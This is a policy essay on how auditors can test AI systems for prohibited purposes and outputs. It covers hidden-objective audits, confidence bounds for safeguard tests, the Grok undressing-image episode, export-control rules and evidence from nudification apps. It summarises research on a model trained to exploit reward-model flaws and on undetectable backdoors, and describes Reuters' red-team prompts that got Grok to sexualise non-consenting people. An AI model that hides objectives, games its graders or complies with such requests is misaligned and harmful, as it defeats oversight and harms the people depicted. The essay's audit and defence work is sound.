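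Human teams have done better with more access to the model and its training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated judges that developers use to rate answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data succeeded. Between them, they searched the data, wrote prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that a person can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but it doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough, since every successful team also had the data.

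The auditors in all these exercises also knew there was something to find. An auditor of a real product doesn't know this, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out hidden behaviour. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model's maker can plant some kinds of behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

### From the adapter to its use

Evidence about training data is most useful where the legal test depends on how someone made a model, as it does under section 72 of the British Crime and Policing Act. Where the provider's documents determine the intended purpose, this evidence can still reveal a conflict with those documents. If the emotion company's documents mention only therapy but its adapter looks like one trained on appraisals, the auditor can ask the company to explain.

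A tendency doesn't show what the developers planned, either. OLMo's developers probably did not set out to build a writer of Midjourney prompts, and a trace left by 0.1% of the data would be poor evidence that they had. Even complete knowledge of a model's behaviour does not establish its purpose. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models to translate a Breakout network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. An auditor with either program would know how the network plays. But Astra wrote that network because researchers wanted to find out whether a language model could do it, and nothing in its 20,486 weights shows this.

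Both customers, the clinic and the call centre, run the same adapter, so the lower limit on errors for identical copies applies no matter how well the auditor reads the weights.

The auditor of the emotion company can still learn something useful from the file at modest cost; Rane's cloud budget was 30 dollars. The auditor could fine-tune a few dozen copies of the same base model on public texts about therapy and about managing staff, using the same rank as the company, which is visible in the matrix dimensions. If the company's adapter resembled the copies trained on management texts, the auditor would have reason to ask what the company had deleted and to include appraisals in the prompts used to test the running product.

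## Testing what the system does and what its safeguards stop

An auditor can run the emotion software to test whether its "fatigue" score measures fatigue, which can't be determined from the labels alone. The auditor films well-rested actors who look sad and tired actors who look cheerful, then compares their scores. If the sad-looking actors score higher, the product is inferring an emotion and labeling it fatigue.

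A single prohibited output proves that a system can produce it. Repeated trials estimate how often it does, and running them with a safeguard on and off shows how much the safeguard helps. These results matter most under rules that cover foreseeable, reproducible output, as part of the EU ban on intimate-image generators does. If 40 of 100 plain requests yield a prohibited image, the auditor has evidence on much of that part of the ban without knowing what the provider wanted. Where a rule depends on intended purpose, the same 40 images are mainly a reason to read the provider's documents more closely.

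### A test protocol

For an image generator, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Define the prohibited output so precisely that two people would classify the same picture the same way. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, but it counts exposed buttocks as intimate. An ordinary bikini therefore falls outside the ban and a thong may not. The auditor should decide such cases before seeing any results.
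2. Collect realistic requests from complaints, public posts and, if the provider hands them over, logs. The photographs should show adults who have agreed to the test.
3. Fix the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, and write them down.
4. Run the trials from ordinary customer accounts, because a provider could switch on its filter only for known testers. Cover every channel, such as the app, the website and the interface for programmers.
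5. If an AI model classifies the outputs, have people check a sample, including images that the model passed.
6. Repeat the whole test whenever the provider changes the model or its filters.

The third step prevents a provider from running several batches of trials and showing the auditor only one without failures. If a system fails in 1% of trials, a batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A provider that ran ten such batches would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures.

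Requests based on past use will miss behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. That may be partly why the team that could only send prompts failed in the audit for hidden objectives.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the system produces nothing prohibited in 300 trials. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

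*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. A quick approximation for *n* clean trials is 3/*n*. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

At a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 prohibited images daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million trials without a prohibited image. The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. If the auditor tested attempts to undress people, and one request in a thousand is such an attempt, a million daily requests would include 1,000 attempts, which at a 1% bound would produce at most about ten prohibited images.

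Related prompts weaken the bound. Testers often write a few basic requests and then reword each one many times, and a filter that blocks one wording will probably block similar ones. A common correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of wordings of each request. The correlation ρ is 0 if the wordings fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For ten requests with 30 wordings each, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 300 trials to about 77, and the bound rises to nearly 4%. If the wordings always fail together, the auditor really has ten trials and a bound of 26%. A test without failures provides no data for estimating ρ, so it is safer to use many different requests than many wordings of a few.

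An average can also hide a consistent weakness. A 1% failure rate could mean that every request has a small chance of getting past the safeguards, or that one request in a hundred always does. The second case is worse, because users can share the request that works. The auditor should repeat every request that gets through, perhaps 20 times. The results are also evidence of whether the output is "reproducible" under the EU ban.

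### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok on the social network X, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). When users asked Grok to alter a photograph, it posted the result publicly. Many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

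Outsiders could count the posts because they were public. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand. Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. They also report a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse.

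| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65% |

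TechSpot (2026) reports another researcher's figure of 85%. With samples this large, chance explains very little of the spread, which must come mainly from differences in definitions, dates and ways of collecting images. Chance matters more for rare images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Based on the totals in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the 101 correspond to roughly 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

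The counts show that Grok produced such images easily and on a very large scale. They do not measure how often its safeguards failed, because nobody outside the company could count the requests that Grok refused. If half the users had asked for harmless images instead, the percentages would have fallen even with the same safeguards.

The definitions used in these counts are also much broader than the EU ban that followed. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Many of the counted images would therefore fall outside the ban. The Commission confirmed in March 2026 that the AI Act did not yet prohibit systems capable of making sexually explicit deepfakes. It was investigating X under the Digital Services Act instead.

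### Testing Grok after the restrictions

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January. Fortune (2026) notes that a subscriber with a credit card on file is, in theory, easier to identify after misuse. Such a safeguard works by deterring people, so testing the system with prompts would not measure its effect. The following week, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

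Reuters then ran a controlled test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

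The drop in the rate from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. Even if the prompts were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten with no change to the system. xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had altered the system. Of the 24 unsuccessful prompts, only seven led to a message calling the request inappropriate. Others led to error messages, no response or pictures of different people. An auditor should count these outcomes separately, since a request that ends in an error may succeed on the next attempt.

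Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. This shows that much better safeguards were feasible, which matters under the EU regulation because recital 12 measures safeguards against the state of the art. It does not prove that the three systems' safeguards were reliable, since even 55 refusals out of 55 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

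The tests also showed why an auditor should test every channel. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website. AI Forensics could still get sexualised images from Grok in mid-January, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Nobody outside the company can count the images that users make in private. Even public posts can be hard to study. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into such images by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

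Testing a filter doesn't show what xAI intended. If the filter blocks nudity but allows bikinis, it may have failed or it may have worked as designed, and the test results would be the same. To tell which, the auditor would need the written policy the filter was supposed to enforce. On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards". The post would settle the question if xAI had written it, but a chatbot's explanation of its own failures is poor evidence of what its makers planned.

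A lawyer told Reuters that British law makes a similar distinction. xAI could face fines if it had not properly policed its tools, but criminal liability might require proof that it deliberately set Grok up to create the images. The test results would help a regulator seeking fines much more than a prosecutor trying to prove intent.

### When a successful test is a crime

The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American law might cover. An auditor who stops there learns little about the output that the EU prohibits. For images of adults, an auditor can go further by getting consent. Point (ba) of the EU ban has no exception for testers, but it covers only images made without the person's explicit consent. If adult volunteers agree to the test and to the specific kind of image, the auditor can tell the system that they have *not* agreed and see whether it refuses.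 The consent has to be freely given, so an audit firm should hesitate to ask its own junior staff.

Auditors cannot rely on consent when testing for child sexual abuse material. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that developers could not test their own models' safeguards against it because creating and possessing such images is a crime. It proposed that ministers authorise testers, such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images from the internet. The scheme was also meant to allow checks for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. A group of experts would help design precautions against leaks and ways to support the researchers doing the tests.

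The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains a Technology Testing Defence. According to the government's factsheet on the law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the defence lets the Secretary of State permit relevant organisations to possess generators of child abuse images for purposes such as testing what the models can do. A commercial auditor should therefore confirm that it has this permission before starting.

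The EU's exception for red-teaming depends on a defence in national law. Even where that defence exists, recital 13 refers only to testing whether a system complies with the ban, so a researcher comparing models for an academic paper might not qualify. An auditor without legal cover can ask the provider for results from an authorised tester. The auditor could also take legal advice on the test prompts, then ask to examine a prompt filter disconnected from the image generator. This would measure only one safeguard, but it would create no images.

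### Models that anyone can download

When a provider publishes a model's weights for others to run on their own computers, the auditor should test the files as users receive them, because the provider's website may use a filter that the download doesn't include. The downloaded files don't change, so other auditors can repeat the trials on the same model. With enough computing power, an auditor can run millions of trials.

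A test result can still go out of date, because other people publish adapters that change what the model does. The British factsheet mentions a web page linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child abuse. Testing the original model would not show what those versions can do. The British government says the offence covering such versions will not criminalise AI developers.

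Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, points out that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not apply to the practices banned in Article 5. Someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for making prohibited images may therefore fall under the ban, but it is not obvious that someone who only distributes weights does. An auditor could show that a set of weights readily produces prohibited images and still not know whether the publisher has broken the law.

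Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Such a search can reveal victims that no test of a model would, but a name on a website does not identify the model that generated an image.

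### A general-purpose model can do almost anything

A positive test is weak evidence that a system was built to undress people, because most capable image models would produce a nude if nothing stopped them. Suppose that all purpose-built undressing apps and 95% of unfiltered general models produce a nude at some point in a long test. The result is then only 1.05 times as probable for an undressing app as for a general model. A provider can fairly raise this point in a dispute about purpose, but it does not help under the rule on foreseeable output, because a widely known capability makes misuse easier to foresee and safeguards more necessary.

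Testing can reveal more about purpose if the auditor also tries harmless tasks. An auditor could upload a photograph of a clothed volunteer who has agreed to the test and ask the app to repaint the wall behind them. A general image editor will usually try to repaint the wall. If the app returns a nude whatever the request, or offers no way to request anything else, it is hard to think of a purpose for it other than making nudes. Grok, by contrast, also answers questions and makes many ordinary edits to pictures, so its compliance with the reporters' requests is much better evidence of weak safeguards than of what xAI built it for.

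## Checking the buyer and the end use, as export control does

Anyone who runs an app that undresses people in photographs can see its purpose, but most dual-use products don't reveal theirs so readily. A pump may suit a dairy and a chemical weapons plant equally well, and inspecting it won't show which of them ordered it. Export control officials have dealt with such goods for decades, and they treat classifying the product and checking the buyer as separate jobs. The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, set out both in detail.

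### Listed products and prohibited uses

For the first job, BIS keeps a list whose entries mostly describe products by their technical features. One entry, which BIS mentions in its definitions, covers valves with a nominal size of at least 5 mm, a bellows seal, and a body or lining of aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. An inspector can check these features without knowing who wants the valve. If a product matches no entry, the exporter can usually ship it without a licence.

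End-use controls are the exception, because they also apply to unlisted products. For example, BIS requires a licence for exports to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and for many sales to organisations on its Entity List. An exporter typically needs the licence if it knows of the prohibited use or if BIS tells it that it needs one. BIS can tell the exporter this even when the goods are in transit, and the exporter then has to stop the shipment.

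The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and the authorities can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller is not protected by failing to ask what a customer wants. An exporter that knows its product is going to a restricted buyer or use needs a licence even if its marketing materials describe only permitted uses. Under the AI Act, by contrast, intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its own materials.

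### The "specially designed" test

Some entries on the list cover items "specially designed" for something rather than giving measurements, which makes purpose part of the classification again. BIS adopted its current definition of the term in 2013, and its *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that the government avoided subjective criteria, such as whether a part is "insignificant".

The exporter first checks that the entry uses the phrase at all. The test then has two stages, which BIS calls catch and release.

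An item can be caught in the first stage if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or functions that the entry describes. A possible misuse is not enough. BIS illustrates this with a garage door opener and an entry for devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. Somebody could use the opener's coded signal to trigger a bomb, but its range is short and its coding simple, so it lacks the relevant properties. A transmitter with a long range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would have them.

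A much wider rule also covers parts, accessories and software "for use in or with" a listed item. Taken alone, this rule would include the screws in a fighter aircraft. The second stage, which doesn't apply to complete products, therefore releases parts, accessories and software that meet at least one of six conditions.

### Classifying a face-tracking module

Suppose the emotion company has written a module that finds a face in shaky video and keeps it in the frame. The company sells the module inside its therapy product, which we assume matches no entry on the list. A defence contractor wants to run the module on the camera of a listed military aircraft, and the relevant entry covers software specially designed for operating that aircraft. The contractor also orders a second version that can follow a face from several kilometres away.

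Both versions are software for use with a listed item, so both are caught. The table applies the six releases, slightly simplified.

| Ground for release | Existing module | Long-range version |
|---|---|---|
| A formal government ruling has already placed it outside the "specially designed" entries | No | No |
| It is a screw, washer, wire or similar small part | No | No |
| It matches, in function, performance, form and fit, something used in an unlisted product that is or was in production | Yes, the therapy product | No, its performance differs |
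| Its developers knew that it was for both listed and unlisted products | No, they had only therapy in mind | Only if records show a civilian use as well |
| Its developers had no particular product or type of product in mind | No | No |
| Its developers made it only for unlisted products | Yes, if records show this | No |

An item needs only one release to avoid being classed as specially designed. The existing module qualifies because the therapy product already contains it, and for this release BIS disregards why anyone developed the item. Even software that began as part of a weapon can qualify once the same software runs in ordinary unlisted products. The long-range version remains specially designed unless the company can prove that it also planned a version for a use such as mountain rescue.

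That proof has to come from documents written during development. BIS lists concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations and contracts, and requires that they establish the facts "in their totality". Without such documents, the exporter can't use any of the last three releases. Later sales don't help, because BIS doesn't consider the first use or the largest market relevant to these releases. A company that acquired the software and doesn't know how it was developed can't use them either, but it may try again if it later obtains the records.

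AI regulators could borrow this rule. Auditors would not have to infer the developers' intention from the code, and honest developers would have a reason to keep dated records. A repository's history would be useful evidence because it is harder to rewrite convincingly than a single memo. However, a company that expects to be asked can describe a permitted use, such as mountain rescue, in its first marketing plan. The release for general-purpose items would also easily cover a large AI model, since its developers seldom have one product in mind, even though such a model may do the controlled task better than software written specially for it.

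### Encryption and the primary function

Almost every modern program encrypts something, so a list entry based only on the strength of encryption would cover a great many harmless products. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export lists, addressed this in December 2009 by removing controls on many products whose encryption is ancillary to their primary function, as BIS's *Identifying Encryption Items* explains.

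BIS later rewrote the exclusion as a test of which products are controlled. A product with strong encryption is now controlled if it is a computer or a digital communications or networking system, or if one of its primary functions is information security or storing or processing information. Encryption that supports a secondary function also makes a product controlled, but only if the component that performs the encryption would be controlled when sold separately. BIS gives the example of a car with a built-in mobile phone. Secure calls are not the car's primary function, and the rules exempt an ordinary mass-market phone, so the phone does not make the car a controlled encryption product.

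The emotion product encrypts its videos of patients. Nobody buys it for the encryption, but analysing video is arguably a way of processing information, so the seller can't claim an exemption from the encryption rules just by saying the product is for therapy. It would have to look at the other exemptions.

An auditor can usually establish a product's primary function by using it and reading its advertising, but these checks don't cover the customer.

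### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar countries tried to write a technical definition of a purpose in 2013, when they added spyware tools to their control list. They defined *intrusion software* as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, while taking or changing data or making a program run instructions from outside. The controls applied to the platforms for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself.

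Defenders also do much of this. When BIS (2015) proposed an American version of the controls, it asked exporters for a letter explaining each item's technical capabilities, and the security industry protested. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other firms considered the definition too broad because it included legitimate products that "hook" into a system and modify its code. Researchers also worried that, under the control on technology, emailing the details of a security flaw to a colleague abroad might count as exporting it. An article in Just Security described how hard it is to write rules that cover FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, but not root kits (tools that hide software on a computer), information about vulnerabilities, or automatic updaters.

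The United States declined to implement the controls and asked the other countries to delete them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. In December 2017, the United States obtained limited changes. As BIS summarised them, one excludes technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and another excludes products that only provide basic software updates. The first exclusion depends on purpose, because the same description of a flaw can go to the software's maker to fix or to a spy agency to exploit.

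BIS adopted the controls in an interim rule in 2021 and a final rule that took effect on 26 May 2022, with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that BIS created ACE to limit the effect on legitimate security work, and that it permits exports to most destinations for disclosure and incident response. ACE has stricter conditions for some countries and for government buyers. Exporters cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

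Export regulators took nearly nine years to arrive at roughly the question that investigators faced with Cobalt Strike, which was whether the network's owner had agreed. Exporters can still use the technical definition to identify which products they need to ask that question about, but the definition could never have separated attackers from defenders by itself.

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, defines cyber-surveillance items by purpose, as those specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter of such an item needs a licence, even if the item is not on the EU's control list, when an authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter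 that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, a product is "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. This test is looser than the American one and has no equivalent of the six releases. The guidelines do not automatically treat facial and emotion recognition as cyber-surveillance, because the technology has many other uses. Software that analyses stored video may qualify if its developers designed it for covert surveillance. A call centre that tells its staff about the cameras is not watching them covertly, so an emotion recognition product used there could fall outside this definition and still break the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work.

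### Export rules for AI

The first American control on AI models was based on training compute rather than purpose. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, unless the weights were already public. The rule also extended the licence requirements for advanced chips.

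BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of the US Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had taken the announcement as the end of the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not remove the entry for weights until 19 November 2026. An auditor who wrote in the summer of 2026 that American law had no control on model weights would therefore have been wrong, even though BIS was not enforcing the control.

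On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) discusses the controls as "unprecedented". The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of how a person intended to use the models.

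Two other American measures control the end use of chips in different ways. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a policy statement of May 2025 on chips used to train AI models. In it, BIS warned that an exporter may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The statement interprets the general end-use controls, which remain in force. But a chip seller is unlikely to find out what a model will be for, and the people training a general-purpose model may not have decided.

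The rule of November 2026 sets a test that is easier to check. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the new end-use control, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in one of those countries or Macau. The threshold is a total processing performance (a measure of chip speed) of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An exporter can look up a customer's headquarters but would have to guess the purpose of a training run. However, the control treats a hospital group and a weapons laboratory from the same country alike.

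The new control also applies if a data centre starts with permitted customers and later takes on restricted ones above the threshold. Whoever holds the chips then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

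On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. An auditor could check most of these conditions without asking about anyone's purpose. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register their exports in advance.

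### Statements, warning signs and visits

Because end-use controls depend on what the exporter knows, exporters collect evidence about their buyers. They usually start with an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the final user, describes the use, and promises not to pass the product on without permission. The emotion company could ask each customer to name the clinic and the therapists, and to sign a promise to analyse only patients.

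Anyone can sign such a statement, so it proves little about what the customer does. It is more useful after a prohibited use is discovered. A call centre that had signed one could hardly claim not to have known the product's limits, and a seller that had never asked for one would have to explain why.

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* includes "Know Your Customer" guidance with a list of red flags. One is a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business. BIS's example is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The list also includes buyers who are reluctant to discuss the end use or who decline routine installation and training. An exporter that notices a red flag has to look into it before going ahead. For the emotion company, the warning signs might be that a buyer calling itself a clinic orders 400 licences for six consulting rooms, refuses the clinical training, and asks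 whether the software can read a staff rota. These signs could have innocent explanations, but the auditor can ask to see what the company did about them.

For some goods, the checks continue after delivery. Officials visit the buyer to see whether the product is there and how the buyer is using it. BIS's *Interactive EAR* includes a section on post-shipment reports for high-performance computers. If BIS can't confirm that a buyer is genuine, it may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which places conditions on further sales. Visits take staff, and abroad they need the host government's cooperation, so officials check only a sample. As with replaying training steps, if there are only a few offenders, a small random sample will probably miss them.

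In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* combined several of these methods for certain advanced chips. Before export, a qualified outside laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities of the chips in every shipment. BIS also expects the recipient to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users connected to China, Russia and six other places. The laboratory can verify the chips' capabilities, but BIS has to rely on the companies to identify the remote users.

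### Files that can be copied

An inspector can check for diverted chips by counting them, because a chip can be in only one place. If a buyer's data centre should hold 1,000 chips and the inspector finds 600, the buyer has to account for the other 400. But if a call centre obtains a copy of the emotion software from a clinic, the clinic still has its own copy, so an inspector who visits the clinic will find nothing missing. An adapter is also small enough to email, so the sender doesn't need a freight company, customs form or installation engineer, through which an exporter can learn of a diverted machine.

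A seller can give every customer a slightly different copy of a model, so that it can trace a leaked file to the customer it came from. This helps only after someone finds the leaked file, and a customer who knows about the marking may be able to remove it. When a company publishes weights for anyone to download, there is no buyer to question.

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse customers, and some companies verify who their users are before granting access. The American government could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users because those users reached the models through Anthropic, but such an order could not have cut off people who already had the weights on their own computers.

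## Evidence from marketing, distribution and records of use

When a publisher lets anyone download a model, an auditor has no buyer to question. But the publisher usually names the file and describes it on a page that the auditor can read without anyone's permission. The description may reveal a purpose that would be hard to infer from the weights.

### Names and tags on downloadable models

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models on two public repositories, Hugging Face and Civitai, using only the models' descriptions and without generating any images. People who uploaded a model to Civitai could tag it "Celebrity" to indicate that it made pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024, 34,439 models had this tag, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Most were LoRA adapters, which a hobbyist can train in as little as 15 minutes from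 as few as 20 photographs.

A model named after an actress is evidently meant for making pictures of her, but it is harder to tell whether the pictures are meant to be sexual. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work).

The researchers then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, based on their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were for depicting identifiable people, 96% of them women. Only 257 of these had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because the person depicted worked in adult entertainment.

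Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hid sexual purposes to comply with the platforms' rules. At the time of the study, Civitai prohibited showing real people in suggestive contexts, but it applied this rule to the pictures on its site, not to what a model could produce. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing modest sample pictures, until Civitai banned models of real people altogether in May 2025. Some uploaders hid little, and one wrote in a model's description that training on an "nsfw dataset" had biased its pictures toward such content. An auditor can give a tag or sentence like that a lot of weight because the uploader had a reason to leave it out, but a modest description is much weaker evidence of a modest purpose.

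### Undressing websites and their price lists

Commercial sites have to attract paying customers, so they tend to be more explicit. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025, *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*) collected 24 undressing sites from campaign groups' lists and from articles that rank such tools. Twenty still worked in July 2024. The researchers went through each site as a new customer would, from the home page to pricing and account deletion, and recorded what they saw. Two of them reviewed the first ten sites separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They uploaded no photographs, so their results describe what the sites advertised.

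| What the site did | Sites, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Specialised explicitly in undressing women | 19 |
| Showed women in some degree of nudity on its home page | 17 |
| Offered to show the person in sexual acts | 9 |
| Required the person's consent in its terms of service | 10 |
| Also mentioned consent at the age check or before making an image | 7 |
| Verified consent | 0 |

The price lists are also good evidence of purpose. Eight sites sold more features at higher prices, and on one, customers could change a person's clothes for free but had to buy the third tier to undress anyone. On the planning account of purpose, the seller's choice to charge extra for undressing is hard to reconcile with a claim that it is a misuse. A consent clause does little to offset this evidence if nobody checks compliance.

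Payment methods are less informative. Gibson and colleagues report in one place that 17 sites took cryptocurrency and in another that 16 did. Five took nothing else, but lawful shops accept cryptocurrency too. Card logos can also mislead. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports Visa branding on 19 of 181 sites, but when the institute examined 28 sites more closely, it found card payments that went through cryptocurrency intermediaries. One site with over a million visitors a month recruited "dealers" to take customers' money through personal payment accounts and pass it on. An operator who arranges payments this way probably expects banks to object, but an operator of a lawful pornography site might expect the same.

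Gibson and colleagues selected sites that offered undressing, so their counts don't measure how often ordinary photo editors have the same features. An auditor needs that comparison to judge how strongly a feature indicates a system's purpose. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* compares 593 adverts for AI-made sexual content on the freelance marketplace Fiverr with 1,028 from other categories, using a language model to extract risk indicators from each advert. Of the sexual adverts, 82.8% offered features that make deepfakes possible and 87.6% broke Fiverr's rules on pornography and deepfakes. Some sellers offered to train a sexually explicit adapter to order.

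An advert can break Fiverr's rules without breaking the law, though. More than half of the sexual adverts were aimed at OnlyFans, where performers sell pictures of themselves. Either a performer or her former partner could order an adapter of her face from the same advert.

### Apps whose makers deny the purpose

Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026, describes tests of apps using AI-generated pictures of clothed women who do not exist. The testers found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could show the women naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing.

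Many of these apps were marketed for other purposes. AI Dress Up, which had over 10 million downloads, was advertised as "dressing room fun". When the testers requested a nude torso, the app blurred the image and displayed an adult-content warning, but they could tap to view it. Its developer replied that the app was not intended for undressing people and released an update with stronger filters. The company behind the face-swapping app Swapify also denied any such intention and described its result as a possible "edge case".

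Testing the output can't refute these denials, because a general image tool may produce nudes that nobody planned. The tap-to-view button is stronger evidence, because it shows that the app detected the nudity and that someone decided to let users see it. It is still weak evidence that the developer built the app to undress people, but it would make it hard to argue that nude output was unforeseeable, and part of the EU ban depends on foreseeability.

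A developer's response to a complaint is also evidence. The Tech Transparency Project retested two apps for its April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*. Both had produced nudes in January but now went no further than bikinis. An auditor should keep a copy of the version tested, because an update that fixes a fault can also remove the evidence of it.

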